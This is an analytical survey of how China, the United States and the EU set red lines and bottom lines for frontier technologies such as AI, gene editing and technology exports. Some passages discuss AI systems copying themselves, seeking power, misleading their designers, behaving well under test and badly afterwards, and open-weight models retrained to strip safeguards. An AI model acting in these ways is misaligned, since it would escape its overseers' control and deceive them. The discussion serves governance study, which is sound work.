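# Red lines and bottom lines in national security governance of frontier technologies

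## National security policy and frontier technologies

Red lines and bottom lines are limits that governments declare when a technology could endanger national security. A red line forbids some conduct, capability or transfer and threatens a response to whoever crosses it. A bottom line is a minimum condition that a government commits to maintaining, whatever else it gives up. Governments now apply both ideas to frontier technologies such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and quantum technology, which are developing fast and whose effects on security are hard to predict. Chinese officials use the two terms routinely, for farmland and diplomacy as well as for science. American and European governments use the terms less but set comparable limits through export controls, reporting duties and product law.

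### Why governments treat a technology as a security matter

The oldest reason to treat a frontier technology as a national security matter is that armed forces can use it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made this case about Chinese AI in its 2026 report *Red Lines*. According to the Chinese version, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the leading Chinese models it examined scored about 50 to 56 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, five to ten percentage points behind the American models. CNAS judged the Chinese models good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, though energy needs and slow response times had held back wide deployment. A coding score is indirect evidence for a claim about military planning. *Wenhua Zongheng*, the Chinese journal that translated the report, also warned readers to treat it as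 American conjecture.

Governments worry about the misuse of AI by non-state actors as well as its use by armies. In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a Tsinghua University collection on such misuse, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) begin by observing that large models are changing how people acquire technical skill and expert knowledge. If terrorist groups or criminal networks can get expertise that once took years of training, governments face opponents they may be unable to find, let alone deter.

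This fear is strongest in biotechnology. In the CNAS report, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on a test of virology knowledge, against a human average of 22.6 percent. Growing a virus also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, but lack of knowledge was part of what used to keep amateurs out. China's planners treat biotechnology partly as a matter of ordinary public safety. The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) puts its calls for strict oversight of biotechnology research and use and for safer storage of biological data in a section on food and drug inspection.

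The main concern with quantum technology is secrecy. Much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and state communications depends on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them. An adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them once such a computer exists, so governments have to act well before then.

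Dependence on foreign technology is another security concern. The main Chinese statement on the whole subject is the State Council Information Office's May 2025 white paper, *新时代的中国国家安全*, issued in English as *China's National Security in the New Era*. The Chinese text acknowledges that other countries still control some of the key technologies China needs, but the English translation omits that clause. CNAS fears that American and other customers will come to depend on Chinese AI models, which sell for as little as one-seventeenth the price of American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Each side describes the other's success as its own vulnerability, which makes security policy hard to separate from trade policy.

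### Training compute and open-weight models

Two technical terms come up constantly in rules about AI. An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, or weights, and training is the process of adjusting them until the model performs well. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. For large language models engineers often estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

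Tokens are the word fragments that developers cut text into. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Lawmakers like this number because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It also depends on specialised chips, physical goods that customs officers can stop. In the Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe American policy as poised between bargaining with China over technology controls and robustly enforcing limits on chips and compute. They think a middle path is more likely. They see the dispute as centred on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that help to build better ones.

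Compute is only a proxy for a model's capability, because better algorithms or data can get more capability out of the same number of operations. A limit on compute can therefore miss dangerous models and restrict harmless ones.

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse requests, close accounts, or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for downloaded copies, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards. CNAS concludes that the United States cannot control Chinese open-weight systems at the level of the model. It therefore proposes warning and coordination, with the Commerce Department publishing a security assessment within 72 hours of a major release, the federal cybersecurity agency issuing alerts, and allies acting together.

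This concern extends beyond American hawks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing worry among Chinese technical experts and policy advisers about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. Chinese labs publish many of those models. Any limit Beijing sets on them has to work before release, because no authority can recall the files afterwards.

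### The holistic approach and the 2025 white paper

Chinese policy on all of these technologies falls under one doctrine, the *holistic approach to national security*. Xi Jinping proposed it on 15 April 2014, at the first plenary meeting of the Central Commission for National Security, the Communist Party body that he chairs. The white paper lists twenty fields under the doctrine, beginning with politics, the military and territory and ending with biology, artificial intelligence and data. Food, finance, culture and the deep sea are also on the list. The government says the scope will change as the country develops.

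The fields of security do not rank equally. The people's safety is the doctrine's stated purpose, and political security is its foundation. The white paper defines political security as, above all, preserving the Communist Party's rule and the socialist system. Officials must also keep other kinds of risk from becoming political. In the context of Chinese rules on AI, this means that a chatbot that produces hostile political content and one that helps write malicious software are both security problems, and the first may well be more urgent. The Five-Year Plan also puts political security first, and it separately calls for stronger security capacity in emerging fields.

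In the white paper, the government denies that it stretches the concept of security too far or seeks absolute security. These denials are difficult to test because its list of twenty fields can grow at any time and has no rule for excluding anything.

The passage on frontier technologies comes early, in the survey of the world situation, where the government calls the new technological revolution "double-edged". AI, quantum technology and biotechnology have given people new powers to understand and change the world, but have also brought "a host of unpredictable risks and challenges" that may reshape the international security landscape.

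The third chapter describes emerging fields as a new frontier for national security, where technology has advanced faster than the means of governing it. Its response is to act early, sort technologies by type and level of risk, and react quickly when something goes wrong. It reports that China has set up a system to regulate and assess AI. For biology, it describes emergency plans and risk controls at every stage from research to use.

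A fourth chapter covers the balance between development and security. The Chinese text describes failing to develop as the greatest insecurity of all, though the official English is milder ("stagnation leads to insecurity"). An official who takes this seriously cannot treat banning a technology as the safe choice, because on this view falling behind is itself a security failure. Any limit therefore has to leave room for the technology to advance.

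### Where the limits, the grading and the self-restraint appear

Chinese policy combines red lines and bottom lines with two other ideas. The first is that scrutiny and safeguards should vary with risk, here called *differentiated evaluation* and *differentiated defence*. The second is that companies should restrain themselves, or *enterprise self-regulation*. Neither the white paper nor the Five-Year Plan's chapters on national and public security join all of these in one passage, so they have to be collected from different places.

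The white paper refers to bottom lines throughout, but they are easy to miss in the English version. It translates 底线思维, literally "bottom-line thinking", as "plans in place for worst-case scenarios", and 守好安全底线, an instruction to hold the security bottom line, as "maintain firm security safeguards". In the chapter on development and security, that instruction directly follows one to make the boundaries of security clear.

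Red lines are rarer, and none limits what a laboratory may build. One protects 1.8 billion *mu* of farmland, about 120 million hectares. Another protects China's right to development, and the translators rendered this red line as "a non-negotiable aspect of national security". The third reference is to four red lines in relations with the United States: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, the socialist path and system, and again the right to development. The right to development bears on technology, since the government immediately goes on to condemn the abuse of export controls. But this red line restricts only what foreign governments may do to Chinese industry. In the Five-Year Plan's chapters on the environment and security, the red lines concern farmland and ecological protection.

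The white paper's third chapter includes grading by risk, which it calls "tiered and categorized management". In the fourth chapter, the government promises to combine institutional rules with 自我约束, literally "self-restraint". The English version uses "industry self-discipline", which makes explicit that industry is supposed to restrain itself.

A binding text comes closer to joining them. The State Council's *网络数据安全管理条例*, the regulation on the security of network data, places three of the ideas within five articles:

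- Article 3 requires work on data security to follow the holistic approach.
- Article 5 grades data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or misused it. Protection depends on the grade.
- Article 7 commits the state to supporting industry associations that write codes of conduct and strengthen self-discipline among their members.

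These articles do not use the terms "red line" or "bottom line", which appear mostly in political documents. They govern data, which is an input to AI and biotechnology but only part of what makes either dangerous. Still, they show that Chinese law already includes grading and self-discipline.

### What each kind of document can bind

That difference matters because governments announce limits in different kinds of documents, and the same sentence can be a legal duty in one and an aspiration in another.

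| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature | Everyone within its scope; regulators and courts can enforce it |
| Chinese administrative regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Everyone within its scope, but it ranks below a law |
| US executive order | The president | Federal agencies; companies only where agencies have legal power over them |
| Five-year plan | China's National People's Congress | Mainly ministries and local governments |
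| White paper | A government office | Nobody in law; it commits the government politically |
| Technical framework | Often a standards body | Nobody, unless a law, regulator or contract adopts it |
| Minister's article | A minister, often in an official journal | Nobody; it can indicate what the ministry will do next |

The word "regulation" can be misleading because in the European Union a regulation, such as the AI Act, is itself a law and applies directly in every member state. The EU's treaties leave national security to those states, so the EU regulates frontier technologies mostly through rules for its common market. In the United States, a president can change policy overnight by executive order, and the next president can revoke the order just as fast.

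China's Five-Year Plan is harder to classify. Its final chapter says the government will divide up responsibility and press for delivery on binding targets and on tasks that include security, while trying to create favourable conditions for expected targets. The instruction to build security capacity in emerging fields therefore belongs with the stricter group, but it has no numerical target, so it would be hard to show that a ministry had failed to meet it.

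The white paper has less legal force than the plan. The State Council Information Office attached a list of the main national security laws to it, and that list is the place to start for a reader who wants to know what a company must do. The white paper gives the reasoning that officials will probably use to interpret those laws.

The AI Safety Governance Framework is one of the technical frameworks and the most detailed of the Chinese documents on AI risk. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released the first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), on 9 September 2024. It wrote the Framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, and to encourage coordination among governments, companies, researchers and others. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, and version 3.0, released in 2026, add rules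 for grading risk.

Accounts of who drafted version 2.0 differ a little. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, says the Chinese government drafted it with professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies. Sheehan and Singer attribute it to the standards body and read it as a statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. Both accounts can be true. Official involvement gives companies a reason to pay attention to the guidance, but does not make it law.

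The Framework is more likely to have influence through later standards and rules. Sheehan and Singer treat version 2.0 as a roadmap for standards, which regulators can later write into binding rules or use in product reviews. Until then, a Chinese developer does not break the law merely by ignoring the Framework, although the same conduct may violate the Data Security Law or the network data regulation.

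## What counts as a red line

Officials use "red line" for farmland quotas, diplomatic warnings and criminal offences, and scientists use it for things they hope no machine will ever do. The phrase means little to an engineer or a regulator until somebody fills in five details:

1. Whom the limit binds: a ministry, a company, a scientist or a foreign government.
2. What it forbids.
3. Where the boundary lies, meaning the test that puts a given case on one side or the other.
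4. Who checks.
5. What happens to whoever crosses it.

Few real limits have all five, and the missing ones predict how a limit will fail. The parties will argue about whether anyone has crossed the boundary if it is vague, and a crossing may never be detected if nobody checks.

A principle, unlike a red line, does not set a clear boundary. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A commander cannot tell from those words whether ten seconds of supervision is enough. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to supply the missing detail in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop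 it and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. It also contains a true red line, a ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but the draft omits a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

A target is a result officials should reach. A ministry that misses one has failed but has not done anything forbidden. A warning level, or yellow line, calls for extra precautions while the work continues, and training compute thresholds usually do the same.

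### Farmland, ecology and "high lines"

Chinese administrators gave the term a numerical meaning long before anyone applied it to AI. In his 2007 report to the National People's Congress, Premier Wen Jiabao called 1.8 billion *mu* of farmland a red line that the country had to hold. This is an unusual prohibition because no single person can cross it: the limit applies to a national total, which shrinks gradually as individual fields are lost.

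The state therefore divides the total into duties that somebody can breach. Planners assign each province an amount of farmland to keep, and local leaders are responsible for keeping it. Under the Land Administration Law, a developer who builds on farmland must bring an equivalent area into cultivation or pay for others to do so. The State Council must approve any conversion of the best protected land. Inspectors compare satellite images, and the Criminal Law provides up to five years in prison for illegal conversion that destroys a large area. In the terms used here, the 1.8 billion *mu* is a bottom line and the rules on individual plots are the red lines that protect it, although Chinese officials use the same name for both.

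The ecological protection red line is closer to a literal line. The Environmental Protection Law, as revised in 2014, requires the state to draw such lines around ecologically important and fragile areas, and they now enclose about three million square kilometres. Authorities in principle exclude people from the core zones of nature reserves. Elsewhere inside the lines, they forbid development except for a list of limited activities, such as grazing by existing residents. A surveyor can use a map to determine whether a mine is inside the lines, but no comparable map exists for AI.

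China's vice-minister of justice, Li Mingzheng, promised at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that China would "precisely set legal red lines and high lines" for AI, China Daily reported. He defined neither term. In Communist Party discipline, a "high line" (高线) is the standard that a good member should aim for, well above the level at which punishment starts. If Li meant the term this way, high lines would be aspirations, and only the red lines would be prohibitions that carry a penalty.

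The pair may instead be only for emphasis. Chinese officials often mention red lines together with "high-voltage lines" (高压线), which nobody may touch, and the English version may have shortened that phrase. The first reading fits the occasion better, since officials at the forum also called for ethics guidelines and technical standards.

Li said these lines still need to be drawn. Government advisers at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in Hainan, also asked the state to set red lines for AI, as Ji reported in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'*. They were worried about jobs and data security.

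### Forbidden uses: the American list

The United States once had an unusually explicit list of things its security agencies could not do with AI. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), issued that October under President Biden, prohibited using AI for nine purposes in national security systems, the computer systems behind intelligence, military command and weapons.

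Agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, to unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer, or to unlawfully disadvantage people because of race, religion and similar traits. They could not infer a person's emotions without a lawful and justified reason, or deduce someone's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone. They could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained supervisors, or to make the final decision on someone's immigration status. Intelligence reports based solely on AI had to carry a warning to that effect. Agencies also could not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

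Most of these prohibitions have a qualifier that narrows them considerably. Two forbid only what is already unlawful, so they restate existing limits more than they add new ones. Others are limited by the word "solely", so they would not cover an agency that tracked protesters for their speech and one other reason. The items on immigration and nuclear weapons come closest to flat bans. The whole list also applied only to uses "with the intent or purpose" of doing what it forbids, which would excuse an agency whose software discriminated by accident.

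A longer, open-ended list of high-impact uses came below the prohibitions, and agencies could pursue these uses if they followed minimum practices. Whether an activity was prohibited or high-impact often depended on how agencies used AI in it. Using AI to help determine an immigrant's classification was a high-impact use, but AI could not make the final determination. Using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence was also a high-impact use, provided that readers got the warning.

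The minimum practices started with a written assessment of purpose, benefits, risks and data quality. An agency was not supposed to use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. It also had to test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators, guard against overreliance on it, and give staff a channel for reporting prohibited uses. Agencies had 180 days to begin and could obtain waivers.

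Judged on the five parts, the framework was clear about whom it bound and what it forbade, adequate on boundaries, and weak on the rest. Agencies had to get an independent evaluation of high-impact systems only "to the extent practicable", and the evaluator could be the agency's own chief AI officer. A footnote ruled out any right that an outsider could enforce in court, so a person whom an agency had wrongly profiled could not use the list as grounds to sue.

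The framework no longer appears to be in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 "and associated guidance". The new memorandum does not name the framework, but Biden's officials wrote it to carry out a section of the rescinded one, so the phrase probably covers it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, reads the change the same way in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), and objects that the new memorandum has no comparable framework for protecting rights. Trump ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, by early September, along with a classified annex, so some of the current limits may be secret.

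The new memorandum forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". It makes commanders and agency heads accountable but specifies no penalty. Its firmest limit applies to suppliers. No company may keep the ability to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the policy. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days. The limit on suppliers has all five parts of a red line, though the word "pattern" is open to interpretation.

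A company that refuses some military uses of its model could cross this line while believing that it is defending one of its own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* asks whether the laboratory, the executive with its own reading of "lawful", the courts or Congress decides. It answers that "the line exists; who holds the authority to set it does not." The Senate draft's ban on AI in nuclear launch would, if enacted, settle the question of authority for one decision, because a president can revoke a memorandum alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute.

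### Forbidden uses: Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union banned eight AI practices in Article 5 of its AI Act, and the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. It added two more in an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Those took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

| Forbidden practice | What takes a case outside the ban |
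|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people into decisions they would not otherwise make | No significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| Exploiting age, disability or social or economic hardship to distort behaviour | No significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits | Any bad treatment that results is proportionate and in a related context |
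| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | The system supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts |
| Scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases | The scraping is targeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to deduce race, politics, religion or sexuality | Labelling lawfully acquired data; some police uses |
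| Live biometric identification in public places by police | Searches for victims and missing people, imminent threats, suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Generating realistic intimate images of an identifiable person | Explicit consent; for providers of general tools, adequate safeguards |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | A legal defence such as police work; for providers of general tools, adequate safeguards |

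The right-hand column shows why lawyers disagree about how absolute these bans are. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, separates absolute prohibitions from relative ones. *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act, is stricter and states that no assessment, documentation or consent can make a prohibited practice lawful. That is true once a case falls inside a ban, but whether the new ban on intimate images applies depends partly on consent, and police may use live facial recognition if a judge or independent authority approves it first. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

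The two new bans matter beyond their subject because legislators had to decide how to treat general-purpose tools. An image generator can usually produce forbidden pictures even if its maker never wanted it to. Selling such a system is unlawful if its purpose is to produce the forbidden material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the recitals to the law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers may still develop the underlying capability.

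This boundary moves, so a company whose filters were good enough in 2026 may be in breach two years later without changing its product. A fixed line would be tidier, but a fixed technical standard would soon be obsolete. A legislature that wanted to forbid AI help with weapons could copy this structure, although testing for such help is much harder than recognising an indecent picture.

A company that breaches Article 5 of the EU AI Act faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Compliance checks are weaker than the penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly scattered, with several authorities in a single country responsible for different bans. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment and that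 the European Commission's guidelines are not binding. A company with customers in several countries could therefore face different interpretations of "significant harm".

The largest gap is a deliberate exclusion in Article 2(3) of the AI Act, which exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, in line with the European Union's treaties. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as public bodies. Recital 24 extends it to systems sold for civilian or police work that an intelligence service later uses for national security (European Union, 2024). A police force therefore needs authorisation under the Act to run live facial recognition at a railway station, while an intelligence service running the same software on the same cameras does not, though national law and human rights treaties still apply to it. Whether the Act applies in such cases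 depends largely on where a government draws the line between policing and national security, which Article 5 does not define.

### Forbidden uses: content in China

China's red lines for public AI services concern the content they produce. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, providers must not generate content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system. The Measures also prohibit content involving separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, harm to the country's image, and false and harmful information. They apply to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China, but not to laboratories that keep the models they build in-house.

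Harm to the country's image is a very vague legal boundary, but it is backed by strong checks and consequences. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. If it finds illegal content, it must stop the output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter. Regulators can suspend the service, and the police can take over if there is a crime. A vague boundary that is strongly enforced may restrain companies more than a clear one that nobody enforces, because a cautious provider will block anything close to the boundary, including lawful answers to users.

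In practice the boundary is also statistical. Under technical requirements that the standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024, testers put at least 1,000 sample questions to a model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The ban in the Measures allows no forbidden answers at all. Any service with millions of users will sometimes produce one, so a model can pass the test and still break the rule every day.

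### Forbidden capabilities and behaviours

Scientists have tried to draw red lines around the machines themselves. The best-known attempt came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the group agreed in Beijing that March, lists five:

- No AI system should be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve and take part.
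- None should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other four.

The wording bans power seeking as an action but bans copying, cyberattack and deception as capabilities, which is far stricter. A model that could copy itself would cross the line even if it never had, and its developer could not comply just by training it to refuse. This is awkward for cyberattacks because much of the skill used to find a hole in a network is also needed to close it.

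The five sentences bind "AI systems", which cannot owe a duty to anyone, so the scientists proposed duties for developers and governments in the second half of the statement. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. Governments would register models and training runs above certain levels of compute or capability. International auditors would judge each country's rules, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. That penalty would also affect companies there that had done nothing wrong. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave the boundaries imprecise, and the scientists called for methods to make them testable before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them.

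None of this binds a government. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm. At a later session the group adopted a London Declaration on cyber and biological misuse. Its priorities include protecting critical infrastructure and strengthening the safeguards on frontier models, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. A government could make progress on all of these priorities without accepting any prohibition.

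In March 2025, the World Economic Forum published *AI red lines*, in which nine members of one of its councils, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, consider what would make red lines workable. The paper separates unacceptable uses, where a person misuses a tool, from unacceptable behaviours, which a system must avoid even when they would help with a legitimate request. For example, an AI agent must not spy through a webcam, however useful the footage would be to the person it is assisting. Penalties after the event are the normal way to police use. For behaviour, the paper also calls for requirements before release, such as a licence or a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular purpose.

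They set three conditions for a good red line. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, it should be obviously unacceptable, and the rule should apply consistently across places and times. They add that compliance should be hard enough to force better engineering, so a simple output filter would not be enough. They test nine candidates of their own and admit several fall short. Legal systems define discrimination and defamation differently. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because the same answer may be useless to a novice and decisive for a chemist.

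Among these candidates, the clearer rules tend to be less important. A rule that an AI system must disclose that it is not human is fairly easy to test, but violations rarely cause deaths. The rule on weapons matters most, but its boundary is one of the least clear. The demand for universality also suits national security poorly, because states habitually make exceptions for themselves. The council allows for one in its ban on physical attacks, which might not cover authorised military systems. A national red line can work well without being universal, as China's farmland rules do, but rivals will then see no reason to respect it.

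### Forbidden transfers

A third kind of red line restricts technology exports. China's commerce and science ministries maintain a catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or requires a licence. The December 2023 version had 134 entries, 24 prohibited and 110 restricted. The prohibited list included methods for extracting and processing rare earths, as well as newly added entries for cell cloning and gene editing for human use. The restricted list included the recommendation technology that chooses what app users see next, which the ministries had added in 2020 while the US government was trying to force the sale of TikTok. In July 2025 they added methods for making battery cathode materials.

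Only the prohibited entries are red lines in the full sense. Restricted technologies can be exported with official approval, which has two stages. The exporter must obtain a letter of intent before holding substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer. After signing the contract, it must apply for an export licence, and the contract has no effect until the licence is issued. Officials can therefore block a deal at either stage, and at the first the buyer has not yet learned much about the technology.

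The catalogue does better on the five parts than almost anything written about AI behaviour. It binds anyone who transfers the technology out of China by sale, investment or technical cooperation, and it covers patents, trade secrets and technical services as well as equipment designs. Each entry has a technical description. The commerce authorities do the checking, with help from science officials, and violators risk confiscation of their gains, fines and prosecution in serious cases.

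Its weakness is that know-how can travel without a contract. An engineer who changes jobs takes much of it with them. Open-weight models are even harder to control. A company that posts its weights online has no buyer and signs no export contract, so it is doubtful whether rules written around trade, investment and cooperation would cover it, and even if they did, customs officers would have nothing to inspect.

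### Implanting an edited embryo

One of the clearest red lines in any frontier technology is China's criminal ban on implanting gene-edited or cloned embryos. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. China had rules against this but no specific crime, and in 2019 a court sent him to prison for three years for practising medicine illegally. An amendment to the Criminal Law that took effect on 1 March 2021 made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo into a person or an animal, or an edited or cloned animal embryo into a person. Serious cases carry up to three years in prison, and especially serious ones three to seven.

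All five parts are present. The law binds anyone who performs the act and specifies the sentence, and the police and courts enforce it. Most importantly, the boundary is a single physical event, the transfer of an edited embryo into a womb, so editing an embryo in a dish for research is not this crime. A clinic leaves records, several people have to take part, and gene sequencing can later reveal what somebody did to the embryo. By contrast, China's Civil Code sets out a principle that research on human genes and embryos must respect ethics and the public interest, and a prosecutor could do little with that principle alone.

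Even this boundary is unclear in places. The article applies only where the circumstances are "serious", and does not define the word. A doctor who edited sperm or eggs before fertilisation might also argue that he had never edited an embryo. But these are marginal cases, and nobody doubts that the article would cover He Jiankui's experiment.

"Loss of control" over AI involves no such event. People hand decisions to a system a few at a time, and each step may look sensible to the company taking it. An engineer who can still switch a system off may no longer understand what it does, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as loss of control. Responsibility is also spread among the developer, the customer who connected the system to other software, and the staff who stopped checking its work. The evidence is less reliable too, because an AI system might behave well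 under test and badly afterwards, which an embryo being sequenced cannot do. This is why the Beijing scientists made deception a separate red line. By the time everyone agrees that control has been lost, there may be nobody able to impose a penalty.

China's legislators banned a step that must come before any harmful change to the human gene pool, rather than trying to define such a change. The Senate draft on nuclear launch has the same structure, and so would a law against starting a large training run without registering it. Limits of this sort cover only the dangers that arise through the chosen step. A system that escaped human control by some other route would not have crossed any of them.

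## What counts as a bottom line

People can lose something vital without anyone having crossed a red line. Governments declare bottom lines to guard against that.

In Chinese policy, a "bottom line" (底线, *dixian*) is a level below which things must not fall. In English, the phrase usually means the main point or the final offer, so an English reader who learns that Beijing has a bottom line on AI may expect a negotiating position.

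### Three meanings of the Chinese term

Chinese officials use 底线 ("bottom line") for a condition to preserve, for a minimum standard of conduct, and, in the set phrase "bottom-line thinking", for planning around the worst case. These uses often appear together. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a Xinhua commentary on Xi Jinping's speech of 17 July 2026, uses the word for a condition to preserve when it compares AI to a fine horse that needs a firm safety 底线 to run steadily as well as fast. It later uses the word for a minimum that developers and users have to meet, when it praises Chinese standards that mark out the ethical "boundary and bottom line" of AI.

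| Meaning | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Condition to preserve | People can always take control of the power grid | Nobody can take control, whatever the cause |
| Minimum standard of conduct | A company removes an unlawful image after a complaint | The company does less than the standard requires |
| Worst-case planning | A hospital rehearses working without its AI system | Nobody prepares, even if nothing goes wrong |

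A company can meet every minimum standard while the condition to be protected fails, and good planning guarantees neither compliance nor the condition. Translations tend to hide the difference between a standard and a condition. Ma (2025), in *AI roadmap key to staving off challenges*, reports that Luo Laijun, vice-chairman of China's main federation of private businesses, told a conference in Beijing in August 2025 that AI needs "security as the nonnegotiable baseline". "Baseline" is probably a translation of 底线. Luo was urging private companies to help strengthen national cybersecurity, so he may have meant a standard for them to meet or a national condition for them to help protect. The English fits both meanings, and "nonnegotiable" makes it sound like a red line as well. The translation of the May 2025 white paper has the same problem.

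### Bottom-line thinking

Xi has used the phrase since about 2013, when he told officials to prepare for the worst in everything and work for the best result. He devoted a speech to it on 21 January 2019, before provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School in Beijing. The speech covered risks in politics, ideology, the economy, technology, society, foreign affairs and the Party itself. On technology, Xi called for early-warning systems and faster legislation in areas such as AI, gene editing, driverless cars and drones. In May 2023, at a meeting of the Central National Security Commission, he added "extreme-case thinking" (极限思维), meaning that officials should prepare for even harsher conditions.

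An official who follows bottom-line thinking starts from the worst case, decides what has to survive it, arranges reserves and backups, and only then pursues growth. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies each harm by its probability, so it may give little weight to a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Bottom-line thinking suits a technology when nobody knows how likely its harms are. It works less well when the worst case has no obvious limit, as with AI, where some scientists take the possibility of human extinction seriously. Preparing fully for that might mean halting development, which Chinese doctrine also treats as a danger.

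Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, tries to turn the idea of a bottom line into a design method. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* asks what an AI "Chernobyl" would look like and proposes three tests for preventing one. The transparency test would let investigators establish who was responsible after an accident. The prevention test involves safety thresholds, worst-case scenarios and redundancy, all familiar from bridge and aircraft engineering. The third test, stopping harm from passing to later generations, extends to energy consumption, "ethical debt" and the breakdown of social structures, which makes the bottom line broad enough to cover most complaints about AI.

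### Losing control without crossing a red line

A hypothetical container port runs on driverless trucks and robotic cranes from several companies. Every machine has a permit and has passed its tests. One truck stalls, and a flaw in the shared protocol sends all the others down the same blocked road. Within an hour the port has stopped. Nobody can take over, because the staff who could direct the cranes by hand left years ago.

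If a government promises that people will always control a critical system and they lose control of it, the bottom line has failed, even if no one did anything forbidden. A red line can also be crossed without making the state less secure, as when someone gets a chatbot to write a banned slogan.

The port is hypothetical, but an official Chinese framework lists this type of failure. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, warns that in automated warehouses, connected vehicles, drone swarms and production lines, one machine's failure can spread until the whole system is paralysed. It mentions flawed coordination protocols, unplanned emergent group behaviour and deliberate infiltration.

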